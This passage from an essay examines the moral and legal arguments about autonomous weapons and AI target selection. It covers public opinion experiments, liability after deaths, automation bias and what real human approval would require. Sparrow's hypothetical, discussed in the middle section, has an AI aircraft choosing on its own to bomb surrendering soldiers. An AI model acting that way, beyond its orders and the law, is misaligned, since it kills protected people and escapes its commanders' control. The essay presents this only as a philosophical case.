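Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, thought that a machine should not make the decision to kill even if it was more accurate than a person. In a passage that Heller quotes, he called such a machine "bloodless and without morality or mortality" and said it could not do justice to the gravity of the choice. He wanted a person to make each decision afresh. The philosopher Peter Asaro similarly argued in 2012, in terms of human rights, that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has judged it justified in that particular case. He thought nobody may hand that decision over to software, because it can match data to criteria but cannot understand what a life is worth.

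Pope Leo XIV holds a similar view. His first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, issued in May 2026, is about protecting the human person in the age of AI (Newsweek, *Pope Leo's Lent warning cites landmark AI teaching*, November 2026). On 30 October he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*, October 2026). That covers hospitals and courts as well as armies. He may also be asking for less than Heyns did, since a person can oversee a machine without deciding each case.

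Heller thinks that Heyns and others who argue this way make machines sound too human. He argues that an autonomous weapon only carries out rules that people gave it, so it decides nothing itself. He also doubts that human killing has as much moral depth as they suppose. Soldiers in a firefight mostly want to survive and have little time to reflect on the value of the enemy's life. Several studies have found much lower rates of post-traumatic stress among drone operators than among soldiers in close combat, which suggests that killing from a distance troubles many operators less.

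Some critics add that killing is honourable only if the killer risks his own life. Heller answers that bomber crews and artillery gunners try hard to avoid that risk, and that exposing soldiers to danger for the sake of honour would waste their lives.

Other critics object that the machine reduces the victim to a "data point". But the people under a B-52 at 25,000 feet are just as anonymous to its crew, and in what the US military called signature strikes, drone crews killed men because their behaviour fitted a pattern, without knowing their names. A victim usually can't tell whether a person or a computer aimed the missile. Heller suggests that if she could, she might prefer a quick death from an accurate machine to bleeding slowly from a soldier's badly aimed bullet.

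Heller has shown that AI did not introduce killing without respect. It doesn't follow that such killing is acceptable. A critic could conclude that signature strikes were wrong too. Most countries have also banned one of the oldest weapons that kill without anyone looking, the anti-personnel landmine. They did so mainly because mines go on maiming civilians for decades, but part of the objection was always that a mine can't tell a soldier from a child. (Finland, Poland and the Baltic states have since left the treaty because of the threat from Russia.)

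A human killer can also show mercy. While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running along a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell didn't fire, because a man in that state seemed too much like himself. The shot would have been legal, so an accuracy test would have counted the man's death as a success, and an autonomous weapon that recognised enemy soldiers perfectly would have killed him. But an artillery crew a few miles away would have been too far off to see the state he was in. The chance of mercy is therefore a much stronger reason to keep people in charge of close combat than of attacks where nobody sees the victim.

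### The sociopathic soldier

In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser tried to find an objection that applies to autonomous weapons but not to driverless cars. They proposed that anyone who makes a life-and-death decision must make it for the right reasons.

Their main example, which Dombrovszki quotes, is a sociopath who joins the army of a country defending itself against an invasion. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he never sees the harm an act would cause as a reason against it. He likes following orders and is good at it. He kills many enemy soldiers and never breaks the rules on civilians. The three philosophers argue that if we are troubled by such a man fighting, we should be troubled in the same way by an autonomous weapon, because it can't act for moral reasons either.

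They also borrow an example in which giving Mary flowers is generous if I do it to cheer her up, but spiteful if I do it to make her boyfriend jealous. They think the reason for killing someone likewise changes what kind of act it is.

The sociopath may trouble us for a simpler reason: we expect him to do something terrible as soon as his orders allow it. If we could be certain that he would always behave exactly as a conscientious soldier would, it would be less clear what his enemies could complain about, since he would kill them only for reasons that would have justified anyone else in doing so.

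Like an autonomous weapon, a driverless car can't act for moral reasons, and it may have to choose whom to hit in an unavoidable crash. Purves and his colleagues distinguish the two because cars have a peaceful purpose and seldom face such choices, while autonomous weapons face them constantly. Dombrovszki replies that killing combatants is allowed in war, so only accidental killings of civilians should count, and by that measure the two machines are more alike. This reply doesn't address their argument that even a lawful killing needs the right reason.

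His better reply is that a person can hold the reasons instead of the machine. Commanders decide what to attack and why, and they want a machine that follows instructions and has no moral feelings. If a commander sends autonomous weapons against a column of invading tanks, she has a good reason to destroy the tanks, and it hardly matters that the weapons have none. But a good reason for fighting a war isn't a reason to kill a particular man. If a program selects him from phone records that nobody has examined, perhaps nobody has a reason to kill him specifically. The argument is therefore stronger against some carelessly used decision-support systems than against an autonomous weapon that hunts tanks.

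Purves and his colleagues grant that a weapon expected to cut civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might be justified even though it acts for no reasons, so they don't treat acting for the right reasons as an absolute requirement. They are also willing to let their argument count against driverless cars, because they think any machine that makes life-and-death decisions should have to meet a high standard.

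### What people actually judge

Public opinion can't show which of these arguments is right, but it has some legal standing. Under the Martens Clause in Additional Protocol I, people in cases that treaties don't cover are still protected by principles that include the "dictates of public conscience". Campaigners for a ban often cite opinion polls for this reason. In 2018, 61% of people across 26 countries opposed autonomous weapons and 22% supported them, according to Ipsos' *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. But Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) warns that people who oppose all weapons will oppose these too, whatever they think of autonomy.

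Experiments can separate the two by changing only who makes the decision. Bigman and Gray (2018) recruited volunteers online in the United States and Canada for *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, with about 240 in most of the studies. Each volunteer read about a decision made by either a person or a computer and rated, from 1 to 5, how acceptable it was for that person or computer to make it. In the medical story, a child faces paralysis after a car accident, and an operation that could cure him has a 5% chance of killing him. In the military story, a missile aimed at a suspected terrorist in a crowded part of Baghdad misses him and kills four children.

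The effect size in the table is the gap between the two average ratings divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.8 is large.

| Decision | Person | Computer | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Life-and-death choices while driving** | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| **Parole** | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| **Surgery, child dies** | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| **Surgery, child recovers** | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |
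| **Missile strike, four children die** | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |

The volunteers objected to machines in every field, and at least as strongly in driving as in war, which counts against the idea that people single out weapons. The gap between humans and machines was smallest in medicine, even though the child could not consent and his parents were out of reach. Perhaps the volunteers cared that the operation was meant to help him, but the stories differ in too many other ways to be sure. In another study, with 485 people, participants judged the computer poorly even when the missile killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to bystanders.

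Bigman and Gray tested a more accurate machine only in the medical story. When the doctor and the computer both had a 75% success rate, 7% of volunteers chose the computer. When the computer's rate was 95%, 72% chose it. But when each volunteer read about only one decider, a computer with a 95% success rate seemed no more acceptable than one with 75%. When the computer could also act as an adviser, 64 out of 100 volunteers wanted the doctor to decide with its advice, 32 wanted the doctor to decide alone and 4 wanted the computer to decide.

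In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) tested whether information about accuracy changes people's willingness to use autonomous weapons. They asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed strike on a suspected insurgent camp in a Nigerian village and to choose between a remotely piloted drone and an autonomous one. With no information about accuracy, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. Telling people that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents doubled the odds of choosing it. Telling them that the autonomous drone was modestly less likely to do so multiplied those doubled odds by about ten. By these ratios, support rose from 7% to roughly 13%, and then to about 60%. A much larger advantage in accuracy made little further difference, and a substantial minority still chose the remotely piloted drone.

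Much of the initial opposition may therefore have come from an assumption that the autonomous drone would make more mistakes. A separate sample of 300 people guessed, on average, that it would misidentify its target about 55% of the time and the piloted drone about 37%. Dignity mattered less to people than Heyns might have hoped. In another sample of 1,037, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two ways of dying, although 41% thought it less ethical for a computer program to do the killing. People who worried more about dignity in general were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many put that worry aside once the drone was more accurate.

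Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, in *Mind over Metal*, tested the same idea in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk, though overall support was higher in China. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. In all these experiments, however, the researchers told people how accurate the weapons were. Outside an experiment, the public would have to rely on an army for that information, and might not believe it.

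Newer polls still find strong support for human control. In February 2026 Morning Consult polled 1,976 American adults, and 79% said a person should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. In the same poll, 21% favoured deploying AI-controlled weapons, while 49% favoured researching them without deploying them (ITIF, *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits*, 2026). Horowitz and Maxey (2026) argue in *Morally opposed?* that the stability of people's attitudes depends on how strong their moral conviction is and on whether they object to the weapon itself or to its results.

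The broadest recent survey suggests that the moral objection to killing by machines is real but narrow. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. A system that destroys enemy units without human intervention was the least popular in every country. Using AI to identify targets for future air strikes was more acceptable. People who objected on principle to killing by machines were less willing to accept the autonomous system, but this objection had little bearing on their view of military AI as a whole. The best predictor of that view was whether people thought AI was good for society in general.

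## Who answers for a wrongful death, and does human approval settle it?

People who object to killing by machine often add that nobody would have to answer for its mistakes. The redress a bereaved family can get already depends heavily on whether the person died in a hospital, on an aircraft or in an air strike, and most of these differences are older than AI.

### After a missed tumour

Suppose software clears a woman's mammogram, the radiologist agrees, and she dies of a tumour that was visible on the image. In the United States, her family can sue the radiologist and the hospital for malpractice. They must show that a competent radiologist would have seen the tumour and that finding it would probably have saved her. If earlier treatment would have given her only a 40% chance of survival, the family gets nothing under the traditional rule, though some states compensate for a lost chance.

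The family can also sue the software's maker, but must show that the product was defective. Missing this patient's tumour doesn't necessarily make the software defective if it finds 80% of tumours, as its maker said it would. In 2008 the US Supreme Court held that FDA premarket approval blocks most state-law claims about a device's design. The 510(k) route, which most AI devices take, generally gives makers no such protection, so families may find it easier to sue over a device that needed less evidence to reach the market. A new EU directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof too difficult.

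### After a plane crash

Independent investigators normally examine a fatal airline accident and publish what they find. Under international rules, their purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame, but the victims' families can learn from the report what happened.

On most international flights, the family doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The airline is liable if an accident on board, or during boarding or leaving, caused the passenger's death, as Holding explains in *Passenger Liability under the Montreal Convention*. Damages have no upper limit, but the family has to prove how much it lost. The airline cannot exclude or limit its liability for damages up to 151,880 Special Drawing Rights (about $200,500), a unit based on several currencies, according to the airlines' trade association, IATA (2024). Above that amount, the airline can defend itself by showing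 that it wasn't negligent. A liability notice from the travel company Mein Schiff also provides for an advance of at least 16,000 of these units (about $21,000) within 15 days of identifying who is entitled to it.

Families can sometimes sue a government too. In December 2025 the US government admitted liability for that year's collision near Reagan National Airport, because both an air traffic controller and the army helicopter's pilots had been negligent.

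### After an air strike

If American soldiers had made an equally careless mistake in combat abroad, the victims' families could not have sued under the same law, which excludes claims that arise from combat or in a foreign country.

Additional Protocol I makes a state liable to pay compensation if its forces violate the law of war. But states have traditionally owed this compensation to one another, and many national courts won't hear a claim from an individual. A family can't easily sue in its own country either, because the International Court of Justice held in 2012 that a state keeps its immunity in another country's courts even when the case concerns grave crimes by its armed forces. A reasonable mistake about a target may not violate the law, in which case the state owes no compensation.

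Criminal law covers even less. Deliberately attacking civilians is a war crime, but an officer who mistakes a civilian for a fighter normally lacks the necessary intent. Commanders can also be guilty if they fail to stop or punish crimes they knew, or should have known, their subordinates were committing. This doctrine of command responsibility doesn't fit autonomous weapons well, because it requires a subordinate to commit a crime, and a machine can't.

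In the United States, the weapon's maker, too, can often avoid liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the maker disclosed the dangers it knew about.

Families are usually left with voluntary payments, and the government that pays decides the amount. After its attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the US military disciplined 16 people, brought no criminal charges, and paid $6,000 for each death. Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated a 2015 strike on Basim Razzo's home in Mosul, which the coalition had mistaken for an Islamic State headquarters. The strike killed his wife, daughter, brother and nephew. The United States offered him $15,000, which he refused. It later emerged that Dutch aircraft had dropped the bombs, and the Netherlands voluntarily paid him, reportedly about €1 million.

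| | Hospital | International flight | Air strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who investigates** | The hospital, the regulator or a court | Independent accident investigators | Usually the armed force that carried it out |
| **What the family must prove** | Negligence or a defective product | That an accident caused the death, and the size of the loss | Often irrelevant, because no court will hear the claim |
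| **Money** | Damages, if the family wins or settles | Damages, with no need to prove fault | A voluntary payment, if the state offers one |

Relatives of the three people killed at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia can also file a claim with an international register of damage caused by Russia's invasion of Ukraine, but the register only records claims and doesn't pay them.

None of this depends on AI. A family has the same trouble getting compensation whether their relative was killed because an analyst misread a video or because of a high score in a database.

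### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons would create a new problem. A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible, because a machine's behaviour was beyond anyone's control or foresight. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft flown by an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It isn't a malfunction. The AI has a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument runs roughly as follows:

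1. A war can be fought justly only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers aren't responsible if they disclosed the risk, or if the machine learned to make choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commander isn't responsible if the machine really chose its own target, since her orders didn't determine what it did.
4. The machine isn't responsible, because holding it responsible would require being able to punish it, and it can't suffer.
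5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He thinks we treat enemies "like vermin" if nobody has to answer for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He compares these machines to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders don't fully control but are too young to bear full blame.

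His argument is about future machines that act on something like their own beliefs and values, so it covers fewer weapons than people often suppose. He accepts that the autonomous weapons of his time were like long-range artillery, whose users take responsibility for shells that land in the wrong place. A drone that recognises propane tanks, or a program that scores phone records, is much closer to artillery than to such a machine.

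### Replies to the argument

One reply is that a commander who launches a weapon she can't predict is responsible for launching it. If I release a tiger in a busy street, I can't excuse myself by saying the tiger chose whom to attack. Schieman, who rejects Sparrow's conclusion, argues that an autonomous weapon can't be praised or blamed, and so serves as a tool that someone else uses.

Sparrow could answer that the commander is guilty of recklessness, not of killing prisoners, and that using the weapon isn't even reckless if its attacks are lawful 9,999 times out of 10,000. But then deaths for which nobody is to blame would be rare. Sparrow accepts that some accidents in war are nobody's fault, and he objects to a weapon only if such deaths are typical of the casualties it causes. His objection therefore doesn't cover an unreliable weapon, because the commander who used it can be blamed for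 recklessness, or a reliable one, because it seldom causes such deaths. His argument then rests on the claim that a killing the machine chose isn't a mere accident, and that claim depends on how seriously we take the idea that machines choose.

Whatever the machine did, a state is liable in principle for what its armed forces do, including the decision to use a weapon. A court therefore needn't find an officer guilty before ordering the state to pay, but this gives little help to a family that can't get the state into court. AFCEA's *Autonomous Weapons Vs. Humanitarian Law Accountability* reports broad agreement that states, commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers could all be held accountable, but after most air strikes a family can't successfully sue any of them.

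Some philosophers have suggested that a senior person could agree in advance to take responsibility for whatever the machine does. That would give the victim's relatives someone to question, but it wouldn't make the volunteer guilty. Punishing her for something she couldn't have prevented would be unjust for the same reason Sparrow thought it unjust to punish the officer.

Critics also point out that the same gap would appear in hospitals. If an opaque program misses a tumour, its makers may have tested it properly, the hospital may have used it as intended, and nobody can punish the program. Sparrow can reply that his first premise concerns deliberate killing, whereas the hospital was trying to save the patient. That answers the charge of inconsistency, but a family can still get some of what it needs when nobody is to blame. Airlines pay compensation without proof of fault, and accident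 investigators explain crashes without accusing anyone. Armies could do both, but finding a culprit to punish is harder, and there may not always be one.

### How often people accept bad advice

Armies usually answer worries about responsibility by promising that a person will approve each attack. Sparrow thinks this avoids the problem of responsibility for a while, but that fast combat and jammed radio links will push armies to stop requiring approval. He also asks whether a pilot is responsible for shooting down the wrong aircraft if she made the final decision but relied on a display where an AI system had labelled it as hostile.

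The value of her approval depends partly on how prone she is to automation bias. The best recent evidence from people in military training is in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In the study, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from nine countries.

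In the easier rounds, where people could check the answer for themselves, cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice about 8% of the time and the public about 18%. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the difference. But the cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the cadets were better at the task to begin with. They got 77% of the practice pictures right, compared with 52% for the public, about what guessing would achieve. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the two groups may have differed in other ways.

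The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure is hard to interpret. The number of rounds analysed roughly equals the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the figure seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the person's first answer and they had nothing to change.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people deferred much more. Their volunteers saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one of them had been marked and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot gave its opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in 58% of cases in a laboratory experiment and 67% in a larger online one. In the laboratory, their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%.

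These volunteers weren't soldiers, and the task was deliberately unlike real targeting. They also couldn't check the image again, whereas the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. That difference probably explains some of the gap between the results. An officer who sees only a name and a score is in much the same position as the volunteers.

Having the evidence in view doesn't always help, however, because an accurate system can make its remaining errors harder to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, giving the radiologists reason to trust the system. When later suggestions were wrong, very experienced radiologists rated only 46% of the mammograms correctly, compared with 82% otherwise. For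 inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80% to 20%.

### Blame and the nearest operator

If approval fails to prevent a death, the person who gave it may still take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When the operator of an automated system takes the blame, this protects the technology's reputation rather than a person.

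Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers soon blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of a crucial water level, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters where the accident began. Elish acknowledges that the operators made the accident worse, but other people had created the conditions for their mistake.

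She also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver faced possible charges. Prosecutors later declined to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

Elish's evidence consists of selected cases, so it doesn't show how often operators are blamed for failures they had little control over. Courts sometimes hold managers responsible. After the Überlingen collision, a grieving father murdered the controller who had been on duty, but a Swiss court later convicted four managers at the air traffic company. The US military punished nobody for the drone strike that killed Zemari Ahmadi. An officer who approves AI-selected targets may be blamed for the errors of a system she couldn't check, or nobody may be blamed at all. Either way, the people who designed the process have little reason to fix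 it.

### What real approval would require

In medicine, the FDA doesn't treat a doctor's review as a sufficient safeguard when she has no time to think. In aviation, EASA wants authorities to ask whether a person could realistically intervene. Israeli officers described approving each of Lavender's names in about 20 seconds. If their account is right, their approval would be a weak safeguard under either civilian approach. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much certainty commanders required. If so, more of the responsibility belongs to the commanders who set that standard.

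Bell (2025), a US Army colonel, says in *Navigating the Minefield* that human control should include awareness of the situation, a system people can interpret, the ability to intervene and clear accountability. Four practical conditions seem most important for someone approving a target.

The officer needs enough time to read the evidence, ask a question and get an answer. The time needed varies by case, but 20 seconds is hardly enough to call a surveillance team. If an incoming missile leaves no time for these checks, the army should hold the people who authorised the weapon's use responsible, rather than pretend that the operator made a considered choice.

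She also needs information that doesn't come from the program. Recording her own opinion before she sees the recommendation may help, but it isn't enough, since Holbrook's volunteers did that and then changed their minds. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to check, and that explanations don't reliably prevent this.

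The officer who approves targets must be free to refuse them. If her superiors count how many she approves, she has a formal right to refuse but is not free to use it. An army could make refusing at least as easy as approving by requiring a written reason for each approval and none for a refusal.

Finally, the army needs a record of what she saw, how long she spent on it, why she agreed and which version of the software she used. An investigator could then tell whether the mistake began with the program, the intelligence file or the officer. The record would protect her if someone had given her false information, but it would also show if she had approved a hundred names without opening a file.

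Armies can also measure how well human approval catches errors. Suppose a program produces 100 names and ten are wrong. If officers catch two of the ten, eight civilians remain on the list, but if they catch nine, only one does. To estimate how many errors officers catch, an army could secretly add names it knows to be wrong and remove them before anyone acts. Airport security services already test their staff by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

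When these conditions hold, it is fair to blame an officer who approves a target carelessly. But a careful officer can still be wrong, and then there may be nobody to punish and no court that will hear the family's claim. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed that states should pay for the civilian harm they cause in war whether or not the attack was lawful, much as airlines pay without proof of fault. Governments would probably resist the cost, and investigators would struggle to verify claims from a battlefield. The proposal covers all weapons, because a rule limited to AI weapons might push armies towards unguided artillery, and families would have to find out whether a person or a program had chosen the target.
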